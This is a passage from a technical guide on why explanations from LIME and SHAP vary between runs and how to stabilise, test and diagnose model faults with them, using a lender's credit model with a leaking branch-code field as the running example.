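The lender's data has twelve fields, slightly too many for KernelSHAP to cover every coalition by default. Raising the number of evaluations from 2,072 to 4,094 removes coalition sampling and roughly doubles the running time. The engineer should also turn off the limit of ten features. Only the choice of background rows will then be random.

For models made of decision trees, such as random forests and gradient-boosted models, the SHAP library offers an exact algorithm called TreeSHAP, which stays fast with many more fields. It works because a tree's output depends only on which leaf a record reaches.

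Take one leaf and one background record, and splice the applicant's fields with the background record's, as KernelSHAP does. For the spliced record to reach the leaf, some number $a$ of its fields must come from the applicant and some number $b$ from the background record. For the other fields, either value will do. (If neither value will do for some field, the leaf is out of reach and contributes nothing.) Now reveal the applicant's fields in random order. The spliced record arrives at the leaf when the last of the $a$ fields comes in, provided none of the $b$ fields has come in yet, and it leaves again when the first of those does. Counting the orderings gives each of the $a$ fields the share

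$$\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}$$

of the leaf's value, and takes $a!\,(b-1)!/(a+b)!$ of it from each of the $b$ fields. TreeSHAP adds up these shares over all leaves and averages over the background. Its work grows with the number of leaves and background rows, whereas the number of coalitions doubles with every extra field.

The result still depends on the background. The library has a second version that needs no background, because it handles missing fields by weighting each branch of the tree by the share of training records that went down it. That version is deterministic, but it estimates a different quantity from KernelSHAP. For boosted models, the default attributions are also in log-odds instead of probabilities. The algorithm works on the columns the trees receive, so if a branch code was encoded as several columns, the engineer has to add up their attributions herself.

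*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) compared LIME with exact Shapley values on tree-based classifiers, using an index of explanation stability. LIME scored lower throughout, with scores from 0.636 for a boosted model on German Credit to 0.829 for a random forest on telecom customers.

### Averaging several runs

For other models, the simplest way to reduce noise is to run the explainer several times and average the results. Suppose that over many runs branch code's attribution averages 0.12 and income's averages 0.10, and that each varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.03. The gap between them then has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.03^2}\approx0.042$. If the noise is roughly normal, income overtakes branch code in about 32% of single runs.

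Averaging $n$ runs divides each standard deviation by $\sqrt n$. With $\Delta$ for the true gap and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of one attribution, the chance of the wrong order is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac n2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

| Runs averaged | Chance that income ranks above branch code |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 5 | 15% |
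| 13 | 4.5% |
| 25 | 0.9% |

The number of runs needed grows with the square of $\sigma/\Delta$. Keeping the error below 5% would take 49 runs for a gap of 0.01 and 195 for a gap of 0.005. When the gap is small enough, it is more sensible to report a tie than to add runs.

The calculation assumes that the two errors are independent. SHAP doesn't guarantee this, because its attributions must add up to a fixed total, so an error in one feature's attribution has to be offset by errors in others. The example needs 13 runs if the errors are independent, 19 if their correlation is −0.5, and 7 if it is +0.5. The engineer can avoid the assumption by calculating the gap in each run and taking the standard deviation of those gaps.

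Hwang and colleagues report that explaining the 9,000 test borrowers in Give Me Some Credit once, with 100 background rows, took about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics processor, or about 9.6 seconds per borrower. Each of their five runs repeated the full computation. At that rate, 13 runs would take about 13 days for the whole set but about two minutes for one borrower. A lender could therefore prepare an averaged explanation before an officer opens a file, but an engineer who wants to scan thousands of past loans would have to limit the repeats to a sample of them.

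Using a larger background has the same effect as averaging several runs. When KernelSHAP covers every coalition, its attributions are averages over the background rows, so the mean of 13 runs with 100 rows each equals the result of one run with all 1,300 rows. Both approaches need about the same number of model calls, but separate runs also show how much the attributions vary between runs.

The engineer can go as far as using the whole training table as the background. On the Diabetes dataset, with 8 features and 313 training rows, this reduced the differences between runs to 0% after rounding, according to Hwang and colleagues. Give Me Some Credit has 36,000 training rows, 360 times as many as the usual background, so one explanation would take nearly an hour if time grows in proportion.

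Choosing the 100 rows more carefully takes less computation but is less reliable. On Give Me Some Credit, Compress Then Explain reduced the share of run pairs with different sets of top-two features from 52.6% to 37.8%. But on German Credit and Diabetes, the top feature changed slightly more often with Compress Then Explain than with random rows. K-Means explanations vary much less between runs, but they can be consistently wrong.

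Averaging does not remove an error that all the runs share. If a straight line fits the model badly around an applicant, the mean of a thousand LIME runs is a precise estimate of a misleading coefficient. The engineer should also let LIME keep all twelve features in every run, because any feature LIME drops from a run enters the mean as zero.

### Deciding when LIME has enough samples

Choosing the number of runs in advance requires knowing $\sigma$ and $\Delta$, which vary between applicants. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) builds this choice into LIME.

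They first showed the problem on a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features and a random forest of 500 trees. They ran plain LIME 100 times on one test case, with 1,000 artificial records each time, and recorded the five features it selected. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied between runs.

The lasso, which selected the features here, adds them one at a time. At each step it takes the feature most correlated with the part of the model's output that the features chosen so far don't explain. S-LIME adds a test before each choice. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the correlations of the two leading candidates, estimated from $n$ artificial records, and let $\hat s^2$ be the variance of the difference between the two candidates' contributions to those estimates from a single record. S-LIME accepts the first candidate if

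$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat s^2}{n}},$$

where $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for the usual 5% level. The factor of 2 is there because the aim is for a second, independent run to make the same choice, and that run has noise of its own. If the test fails with a p-value of $p$, S-LIME draws more records, up to

$$n'=n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2,$$

and starts the selection again. With 1,000 records and a p-value of 0.20, for instance, it would go up to about 3,800. This is the same square law as in the averaging example, applied separately to each applicant and each choice.

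Two features with exactly equal influence would never pass the test, so the user sets a maximum number of records. Zhou and colleagues set it to 10,000 and ran LIME and S-LIME 20 times each on a breast-cancer case. The mean Jaccard similarity for the leading feature was 0.61 with LIME and 1.0 with S-LIME. For the top five features, it was 0.59 with LIME and 0.85 with S-LIME, and the remaining variation came from two features with nearly equal influence.

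A harder test used a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 features (25 measurements at 24 points in time). For two patients, LIME's similarities ranged from 0.17 to 0.37, while S-LIME's ranged from 0.78 to 1.0 with up to 100,000 records. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with a few features may not approximate such a network well, so S-LIME's explanations can be repeatable but still wrong.

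BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which Dylan Slack and colleagues published in 2021, treat the coefficients of the simple model as uncertain. They start from a prior distribution and update it with the outputs of the model being explained on the altered records. Each attribution comes with a credible interval, a range that contains the coefficient with a stated probability if the prior and the linear form are right. The interval narrows as the sample grows, so the user can decide when it is narrow enough to stop sampling. Zhou and colleagues call S-LIME a counterpart of this approach that needs no prior.

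An interval for each attribution doesn't directly settle the order, and Hwang and colleagues point out that Slack's evaluation didn't address disagreement between rankings. In the averaging example, after 13 runs, ordinary 95% intervals would be about 0.104 to 0.136 for branch code and 0.084 to 0.116 for income. They overlap, although the chance of the wrong order is already below 5%. A person who treated every overlap as a tie would be too cautious. (How reviewers respond to intervals is a separate matter.)

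### The width of LIME's neighbourhood

Users can also make LIME more stable without extra samples by widening the neighbourhood, so that distant artificial records count for more. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) explain in *OptiLIME* that this works because a regression estimates a slope more precisely when its data points are more spread out. They also explain that the fit gets worse as the neighbourhood grows, because a straight line approximates a curve well only near the point where it touches the curve.

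They illustrate the conflict with data from the curve $y=x\sin x+10$ between 0 and 10. At $x=4$ this curve falls by about 3.4 per unit of $x$. A straight line fitted to the whole range with equal weights rises by about 0.36 per unit and accounts for only 8% of the variation in $y$. With a very wide neighbourhood, an explainer at $x=4$ would return something close to that line under every seed, so its slope would be highly repeatable but have the wrong sign.

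With OptiLIME, the user sets a minimum quality of fit, measured by $R^2$ (the share of the variation in the model's output that the line accounts for), and the method searches for the widest neighbourhood that achieves it. In the example on the curve, the target was 0.9, and the search tried 20 random widths followed by 40 refinements, which is a lot of computation for one explanation. Zhou and colleagues note that the method also doesn't improve stability at any given width. Its main benefit is that the user sees the fit alongside the explanation and can reject the explanation if no width is acceptable.

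Visani and colleagues also criticise LIME's ridge penalty. The penalty helps with noisy data, but LIME fits the model's own outputs, which contain no noise. In a narrow neighbourhood the sample weights are small, so the penalty dominates and pulls the coefficients towards zero.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, traced much of LIME's instability on images to the combination of its sampling and weighting. LIME switches each region of a picture on or off with equal probability, then weights a picture with $k$ regions off by $e^{-k/\sigma^2}$. With 20 regions and the default kernel width for images, $\sigma=0.25$, a typical picture has ten regions off and a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Only about 2 pictures in 100,000 have at most one region off. Almost every sample therefore has a negligible effect, and the explanation depends on the few that happen to have the fewest regions off.

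One version of GLIME builds LIME's weights into the sampling. It keeps each region on with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and weights all pictures equally, and its explanations converge to LIME's as the number of samples grows. On 100 ImageNet photographs, LIME's top 20 regions had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.4 between seeds with more than 2,000 samples at the default width. GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples.

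That result is weaker than it looks for this version. At $\sigma=0.25$ the formula switches a given region off about once in nine million draws, so 400 pictures with 20 regions would almost certainly all be copies of the original. Identical pictures can't show which region matters, so the regression would give every region the same coefficient, and a program that breaks ties in a fixed order would then show perfect stability. At a width of 1 the formula switches off 27% of regions, which avoids the problem, and Tan and colleagues report that GLIME still needed fewer samples than LIME across the widths they tried. Another version, which adds random noise to the picture instead of switching regions off, doesn't have this problem.

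The lender would probably gain little from GLIME. At LIME's default width for tables, an artificial applicant who differs from the real one in all twelve fields still has a weight of about 0.17, so vanishing weights are unlikely to be why the lists vary.

### Which LIME variants have recent evidence

These methods date from 2020 to 2023, and an engineer has little evidence for choosing among them. Knab and colleagues found no public code for half of the LIME variants in their 2025 survey. Many papers compared a new variant only with standard LIME. Those that included other variants often chose S-LIME or BayLIME because both had public code.

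BayLIME, a different method from BayesLIME, uses prior knowledge about the features to stabilize the coefficients. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists the risk of bias from a wrong prior as its main limitation. If a lender set a strong prior of zero for branch code, on the grounds that a branch can't cause a default, the explanations would be very stable but would hide any reliance the model had on branch code. The paper includes a table with links to repositories for BayLIME, GLIME, OptiLIME and DLIME, among others. These may not be maintained, so it is worth checking that the code runs with current libraries before building a workflow on it.

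DLIME removes the random draw. It groups the training records into clusters, finds the cluster nearest to the applicant and fits the linear model to the real records in it, so the same applicant always gets the same explanation. But if an applicant is unlike any past borrower, her explanation is based on people who don't resemble her. Visani and colleagues warn of poor approximations wherever training records are sparse.

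In *ITL-LIME*, Raza, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods on four small health datasets of 523 to 763 records. They trained two models on each dataset, explained 40 records from each and repeated every explanation five times. The table gives the range of averages across the eight combinations of dataset and model. AUC measures how well the simple model reproduces the original model's classifications, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect match.

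| Method | Jaccard similarity of the top three between runs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79–0.92 | 0.75–0.81 |
| S-LIME | 0.94–1.00 | 0.81–0.86 |
| BayLIME | 0.95–1.00 | 0.81–0.88 |
| DLIME | 1.00 | 0.84–0.88 |
| ITL-LIME | 1.00 | 0.89–0.92 |

All the variants were more stable than standard LIME and nearly always fit better. ITL-LIME, the paper's own method, did best. It adds real records from a larger, related dataset with the same fields, so a lender with plenty of loans from an established region could use it for a small new one. The comparison doesn't include OptiLIME, GLIME or BayesLIME.

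DLIME's perfect stability score follows from its design, so a buyer can't use it to judge quality. Choosing an explainer by stability alone can mean choosing a less faithful one. For the neural network on patients from Guam, another variant called ALIME was less stable than DLIME, with a similarity of 0.94, but matched the network better, with an AUC of 0.889 against DLIME's 0.852.

### Recalibrating the model on altered inputs

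LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on the model's outputs for records unlike any in the training table. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) investigated how reliable those outputs are and found that neural networks could be badly miscalibrated on altered inputs. A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.7, about 70% turn out positive. For most of the models they tested, the calibration error grew with the share of features altered.

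Their remedy, ReCalX, adjusts the probabilities. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, set out the procedure:

1. Divide the possible alterations into ten bands by the share of features they change.
2. For each band, take validation records with known outcomes (200 in the experiments) and make ten altered copies of each.
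3. Find the temperature $T$ for that band, a number that divides the model's raw scores before it turns them into probabilities, that best fits the known outcomes. With $T=2$, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81.
4. Whenever the explainer queries the model, apply the temperature for the band in question.

Dividing by a temperature never changes which class has the highest score. On four tabular datasets with two kinds of network, ReCalX reduced the largest calibration error by 75% to 92% in six of the eight cases, and by 59% and 7% in the other two. Ordinary recalibration, which fits one temperature to unaltered records, increased that error in seven of the eight cases.

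The explanations also improved. On a dataset about electricity prices, the researchers removed the three features with the highest average attributions and retrained the network. Its loss rose by 33% when they used the recalibrated explanations to rank features and by 24% when they used the original ones, so the recalibrated ranking was better at finding features that mattered. For image models, the explanations also changed less when the input changed slightly. The researchers didn't measure how much attributions vary between seeds, so it is unclear whether ReCalX reduces explainer noise.

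Decker and colleagues also prove a bound on how far miscalibration can distort a single explanation, but it is too loose to be useful, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments. At 95% confidence, the bound on the mean squared difference per feature is at least 4.9, but for two SHAP explanations of a probability that difference can never exceed 4.

Recalibration also makes the explanation less faithful, because it describes an adjusted version of the model while the lender's decisions come from the original. If the original's predictions change sharply on unusual combinations of fields, an engineer may want to know that, and recalibration could hide it. A temperature can make a probability more or less extreme, but it can't move it across 0.5. For a lender whose borrowers default 7% of the time, the right prediction for an applicant with every field blanked out is 0.07, which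 no temperature can produce from an output above 0.5.

### Using a model that needs no explainer

The most drastic remedy is to replace the model with one that people can read directly. In 2019 Cynthia Rudin argued for doing this wherever the stakes are high, because an explanation added after training may not match what the model computes. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each field by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the formula shows how each field contributed to a decision. Explaining that decision doesn't require drawing artificial applicants or fitting a simpler model, which might fit badly. In the lender's case, anyone who looked at the fitted model could see the weights on the arrears branches.

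Knab and colleagues note that such a model may be less accurate, and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos write that tree-based models consistently did best on tabular data until recently. With twelve fields, the lender can measure the loss in accuracy in an afternoon by training a logistic regression on the same loans. It should leave branch code out of both models, because the leak inflates the accuracy of any model that uses that field.

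A readableType of model also becomes hard to read if it grows too large. Zhou and colleagues give the examples of a decision tree with hundreds of leaves and a linear model with many non-zero weights. Even in a small model, correlated fields can make explanations unstable. If income and savings rise and fall together, weight can shift from one to the other with little effect on the regression's predictions, so the main reason given for the same applicant may be different in next year's model.

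## Diagnosing a fault from attributions

An applicant with a good income, ample savings and no missed payments gets a predicted default probability of 0.70. The loan officer finds this odd and tells the engineer, who runs KernelSHAP once. The top three features are loan size, payment history and application channel, which records whether someone applied online, by phone or in person. A lender would expect the first two to matter, so the engineer suspects the third. She guesses that the website may once have attracted a bad batch of borrowers and spends a week on the channel data. The feature actually at fault is branch code, which ranked fourth.

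With another seed, she might have gone straight to branch code. Noise can therefore lead the engineer to blame a harmless feature or miss the one causing the fault.

### How often one run misleads

Suppose that loan size and payment history make this applicant's top three in every run, and the other two fields compete for third place. Branch code gets it in 70% of runs and application channel in 30%. The channel field is harmless, because the lender records it before the decision and it has only a small, legitimate effect on the prediction. One run then misses the culprit 30% of the time, and each time it offers a harmless field instead. (If more than one place were open, the two errors could also happen separately.)

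The engineer can run the explainer five times and go with the majority. She still gets the wrong answer if application channel appears in three or more of the five runs, which has a probability of

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.3^{\,j}\,0.7^{\,5-j}\approx 0.16.$$

So a majority of five misses branch code 16% of the time and wrongly flags application channel 16% of the time. More runs reduce the error further, as the middle column shows:

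| Runs in the vote | Vote misses branch code if it appears in 70% of runs | Vote misses branch code if it appears in 30% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 16% | 84% |
| 11 | 8% | 92% |
| 25 | 2% | 98% |

The right-hand column is for a biased explainer, which omits branch code more often than not. The cause might be a poor linear fit or the splitting of branch code into yes/no columns. Neither voting nor averaging can correct this bias, and extra runs only make the mistake more certain.

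The table also assumes independent runs. Runs on the same model and applicant are independent if each has its own seed and draws its own background rows. If they share the background rows, they share part of the error. If they shared all of it, five runs would always agree and the error rate would stay at 30%.

Engineers often look at several applicants instead of rerunning one. Suppose an engineer views one run for each of ten similar applicants, with the same 30% chance of seeing application channel each time and independent noise. The probability that she sees it at least once is $1-0.7^{10}$, or 97%. She will almost certainly see branch code too, since the chance of missing it ten times is about six in a million. She is therefore very unlikely to overlook the culprit, but nearly certain to also see a harmless field with a suspicious name. Counting how often each field appears helps her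 tell them apart. On average, branch code appears in seven of the ten lists and application channel in three, and the channel field has only a 5% chance of appearing in more than half.

This is arithmetic, and nobody seems to have tested it on people. No published study appears to vary the amount of explainer noise and measure how often engineers then find the fault. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) comes fairly close, but it varies the number of explanations instead. In its simulations, a program had to detect a planted fault in a table's missing values from the explanations alone:

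| Explanations seen | Accuracy with SHAP | Accuracy with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 55% |
| 10 | 84% | 57% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 76% |

Pooling SHAP explanations turned weak evidence into near certainty. Pooling LIME explanations helped much less, perhaps because LIME was noisier or because its coefficients carry little information about this kind of fault. The simulations can't distinguish between these two causes. Crowd workers, 20 for each method, did worse than the program, but they also did better with SHAP, averaging 67% compared with 48% for LIME.

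### What people find when they debug with explanations

Most of the evidence from human studies dates from 2020 to 2022 and concerns images. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in image classifiers' training data, in their weights and in the images they received after training. They tried 15 attribution methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP.

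In one test, the researchers placed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The classifier learned the backgrounds so well that it classified 97% of them correctly with no animal in the picture. The attributions revealed this reliance on the background. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, they scored between 0.78 (KernelSHAP) and 0.98 against a reference map of the background, with LIME at 0.88. However, the researchers had weighted the reference map by the attributions for the background on its own, which made high scores easier to get. Against a plain mask of the background, LIME and KernelSHAP scored just under 0.6, and two gradient-based methods scored below 0.1.

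Attributions were little use for finding mislabelled examples. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the attributions for a mislabelled image with those from a model trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. An attribution map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, and those parts may be the same, such as the dog in a photo, whether or not the label is right.

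They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw dog photographs with the model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. These were the median ratings with three gradient-based methods:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
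|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see it naming the wrong breeds. Most said the background model's attributions did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people relied primarily on the predictions, but acknowledged that this may be specific to a task where anyone can spot a wrong answer. The lender's engineer cannot check predictions this way, because a new loan may take months to default.

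An explanation can make a mistake look more reasonable. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, showed people the outputs of a program that reads handwritten digits. The participants who were also given similar training images as an explanation rated the program's errors as slightly more correct than the others did (1.82 against 1.62 out of 5 in the first of two experiments). These were explanations by example, so the effect may not occur with attributions.

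Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) had more encouraging results in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*. They gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour with a faulty classifier for ten bird species. One planted fault was a cactus in every training photograph of the Gila woodpecker and in no others. The practitioners could view attribution maps for single images, read summaries of the features the model used across many images, and search for a feature such as "cactus". Two-thirds identified bugs successfully. The average was 3.5 bugs with a suitable correction, and experienced participants found up to 7.

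The study had no group without explanations, so it is hard to tell how much of this success came from them. The researchers also directed every participant to four particular failures after a period of free exploration, and they omitted from their plots three experienced participants who found fewer than two bugs.

Some participants formed a hypothesis from a handful of images, never checked it, and proposed the wrong correction. One decided early that the model was biased towards colour, then saw confirmation in species after species. Others assumed that whatever the maps highlighted in correctly classified images must be a legitimate feature. Participants rarely looked for cases where the model was right for the wrong reason unless the researchers prompted them. The lender's leak is such a case, because the model's predictions for past loans are excellent.

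All of these people saw one fixed map per image. Someone who settles on a hypothesis after a few images would presumably also settle on one after a few noisy runs, even though the evidence would be worse.

### Faults that nobody knows to look for

An engineer who already suspects branch code can look up its attribution. Finding a fault she hasn't thought of is harder. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They trained some models to rely on a planted signal, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, and others to ignore it.

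When the tag was in the picture, gradient-based attributions highlighted it whether or not the model relied on it. For the dog photographs, plain gradients matched a tag-only map slightly better when the model ignored the tag (0.76) than when the model depended on it (0.71). None of the attribution methods worked reliably for a blurred background, which is harder to see than a tag.

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model, and warned only half of them about possible planted signals. Among those not warned, the median rating for the faulty model was 4 out of 5 with no explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. So explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Only the group that had the warning and used a method that tests for named concepts rejected it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in reply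 that some explainers may be able to detect unknown signals.

A more recent experiment makes the false alarms look worse. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained classifiers on photographs of cats and dogs under three conditions. In the first, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was useless, and in the third it did not appear at all. The models in the first condition clearly used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 on similar pictures to 0.79 on pictures where it was equally common on cats and dogs.

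The attributions hardly reflected this difference. In all three conditions, pixels in a watermarked area got about twice the average importance. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, while whether the watermark had been a useful or useless clue in training explained 2% or 3%. The methods seem to respond mainly to bright, sharp-edged shapes. An engineer who used one of them to diagnose the fault would have correctly identified the watermark in the first condition, but she would have wrongly identified it in the other two as well.

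The experiment used gradient-based or similar methods, not LIME or KernelSHAP, so its figures don't transfer to a lender's table. The lesson about reruns still applies, because these false alarms don't come from random draws and would persist however many seeds were tried.

### An impossibility result for SHAP

There is also a mathematical reason not to treat an attribution as a diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. It is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate function of each field, a field's attribution depends only on that field's function.

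A made-up model with income as its only field shows the problem. Take an applicant who earns 30,000.

- Model A predicts 0.30 for every income between 25,000 and 35,000, and its average prediction over the background data is 0.20. Income gets an attribution of 0.10, although a raise of a few thousand would change nothing.
- Model B's prediction falls from 0.30 at 25,000 to 0.10 at 35,000 and passes through 0.20 at 30,000. Its average is also 0.20. Income gets an attribution of zero, although a raise would help a lot.

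Completeness forces both results, because it ties the attribution to the average, and the average depends on how the model treats people far from this applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this freedom is unlimited for sufficiently flexible models, a class that includes ordinary neural networks. Pick any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, and some model has both. It follows that no test that uses only the attribution can be reliable for every model. If sensitivity is the worst-case probability of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity the worst-case probability of clearing a model that lacks it, then

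$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

and a coin toss does just as well.

The theorem describes the worst case, and the lender's model may be far from it. It also covers only small changes around the applicant and assumes that the background records lie outside that range. The engineer wants to know whether the prediction would differ at another branch, which involves the field's whole range, so the theorem does not directly apply. It also does not cover LIME.

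Experiments in the same paper suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived models. The researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could identify the features that most affected the output near a given input. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because they also measure how the output changes near the input, but on images every method was close to guessing.

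Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly instead, by changing the input and observing the output. They also calculate how many model evaluations this takes. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and an engineer wants to detect whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials detect this with a probability of at least 92% for a single feature. Ten features that may act jointly require about 20,000 evaluations, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct testing therefore takes few evaluations once the engineer has a particular feature in mind, and an attribution, even a noisy one, can suggest which feature to test.

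### Turning an attribution into a claim that can fail

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that debugging needs interpretations that someone could in principle disprove, and it repeats an older complaint that heatmaps often help intuition without producing such claims. "Branch code looks important" is hard to disprove. Before she looks further, the engineer can write down a more testable prediction, such as: *for most applicants from the arrears branches, changing only the branch code to an ordinary branch will lower the predicted probability by at least 0.10.* She should write an equivalent prediction for application channel, the rival explanation.

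The next step is to repeat the explanation with new seeds and for similar applicants, preferably ones not used to form the hypothesis. The count should cover every field and follow a rule fixed in advance, such as requiring a field to appear in more than half of the lists. For images, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) similarly replaces picture-by-picture inspection with statistical tests across the whole dataset. It divides each image into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and runs the tests on the rankings.

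Experts also generalise from too few cases. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, rechecked the published label of one component of a small language model. The label was "previous-token head", which means a component that attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. On 150 new texts, the component attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

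Running an explainer repeatedly can show that an attribution is typical of its output, but confirming that the attribution is true requires a test on the model. Such tests can change people's minds. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), eight participants guessed what was wrong with a program that had learned by trial and error, then requested video clips of its behaviour to check, and six of them revised their guess.

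### Changing the feature

The simplest test is to change the applicant's branch code, leave the other eleven fields as they are, and run the model again. If switching to an ordinary branch drops the prediction from 0.70 to 0.45, while changing the application channel only moves it to 0.69, then the prediction for this applicant depends much more on the branch code than on the channel. The test uses no random seed, so the result is the same every time. With 40 branches, 40 evaluations cover every possible value.

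With only twelve fields, she could skip the explainer. Trying 20 alternative values for each field takes 240 evaluations per applicant, whereas one default run of KernelSHAP with 100 background rows takes about 207,000 evaluations (2,072 coalitions times 100 rows). The explainer becomes more useful when there are hundreds of fields, or when several matter only in combination.

To test the whole model rather than one applicant, she can use the "spurious score", with which Adebayo and colleagues verified their planted faults in 2022. It is the share of inputs that switch to the suspect class once they carry the suspect signal. She would take applicants from ordinary branches whom the model rates as low risk, change their branch code to that of an arrears branch and count how many it then rates as high risk. The researchers called a model faulty if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored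 below 0.1, which gave them clear-cut cases for an experiment, but a lender should worry at scores well below 0.85.

The altered applicant in this test may combine values that never occur together, such as a branch in one city and a postcode in another, as with KernelSHAP's spliced records. The test can also go wrong if a second field carries the same information as the one being changed. If the table also lists the account manager, and only certain managers handle arrears, changing the branch code alone may barely change the prediction. The engineer should change such fields together.

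A large drop proves that the model uses branch code, but not that using it is a mistake, since some branches might serve riskier borrowers. To check, she has to find out how the field was recorded, for instance by comparing the branch codes on a sample of original application forms with those in the training table. If the codes of defaulted loans changed after the borrowers fell behind, the field is leaking the outcome. She can't learn this from an explainer, because the model doesn't contain the field's history.

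### Retraining without the feature

The engineer can also remove branch code from the training table and retrain. This tests something slightly different, how well a model can perform without the field, and the result is easy to misread.

If she scores both models on held-out past loans, the one without branch code will look worse, because those loans contain the same leak. Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment showed the same pattern. On pictures where the watermark was still a clue, models that had learned to use it scored 0.92, compared with 0.89 for models trained with a useless watermark. On pictures where it was no longer a clue, they scored 0.79, compared with 0.89. A fair comparison would use loans with the branch code as it stood on the day of the application.

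If accuracy hardly changes, that doesn't clear branch code either. The new model may have found the same leak in the account manager's name. She should also train each version with several seeds, since two models can differ by chance alone. (Confirming that a repair has worked raises further problems, which belong to a later stage.)

### Planting a known fault

The engineer may also want to know whether her explainer would reveal this kind of fault at all. To test that, she needs a fault she knows is present. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a procedure that Bastings and colleagues proposed for text classifiers. The tester inserts a known shortcut into the training data, verifies that the trained model uses it, and checks whether the attributions rank it near the top. According to the paper, this provides a ground truth that human judgements about the right evidence can't.

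For the lender it could work like this:

1. Add a meaningless column, "form version", to a copy of the training table. Give version 7 to 40% of the loans that defaulted and 2% of the rest.
2. Add a decoy column with the same values, and give version 7 to about 5% of all loans at random. With a default rate of 7%, it is then about as common in both columns.
3. Train a model on this copy with the usual recipe.
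4. Change each column's value for a few hundred applicants. The predictions should respond to the planted column and hardly at all to the decoy.
5. Run the explainer with many seeds on applicants who have version 7 in both columns, and count how often each column reaches the top three.

The two counts estimate the rates that the calculation at the start of this section assumed, 70% for the culprit and 30% for the harmless field. The decoy is essential because without it, every method would have appeared to succeed in the watermark experiment.

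A single planted fault may be easier or harder to find than the real one, so varying its strength can help. *Hide and Seek* (2026) does this for image classifiers by raising the share of pictures that contain a shortcut from 0% to 100% in steps. As the model relies more on the shortcut, the attributions for the real content of the pictures should shrink. In the lender's version, the engineer would lower the 40% in steps and note the level at which the planted column drops out of the top three. She would probably also miss a real leak weaker than that.

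Finally, she could give the model to a colleague who does not know about the extra columns and ask what is wrong with it. Participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study mostly failed at this when they had no warning of the fault, and the lender will have no warning of its next one.

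## Choosing between conflicting explanations

The lender's engineer explains the same prediction twice, once with KernelSHAP and once with LIME. Both methods rank loan size and payment history in the top two. KernelSHAP ranks branch code third, while LIME ranks application channel third, so she has to decide which field to investigate.

She should first find out whether the methods really disagree. If she reruns each one ten times and KernelSHAP switches between the two fields, the conflict may be just explainer noise. If each method's results stay the same across runs but still differ from the other's, more runs won't resolve the conflict, because the methods measure different things or at least one of them is wrong.

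### How often methods disagree

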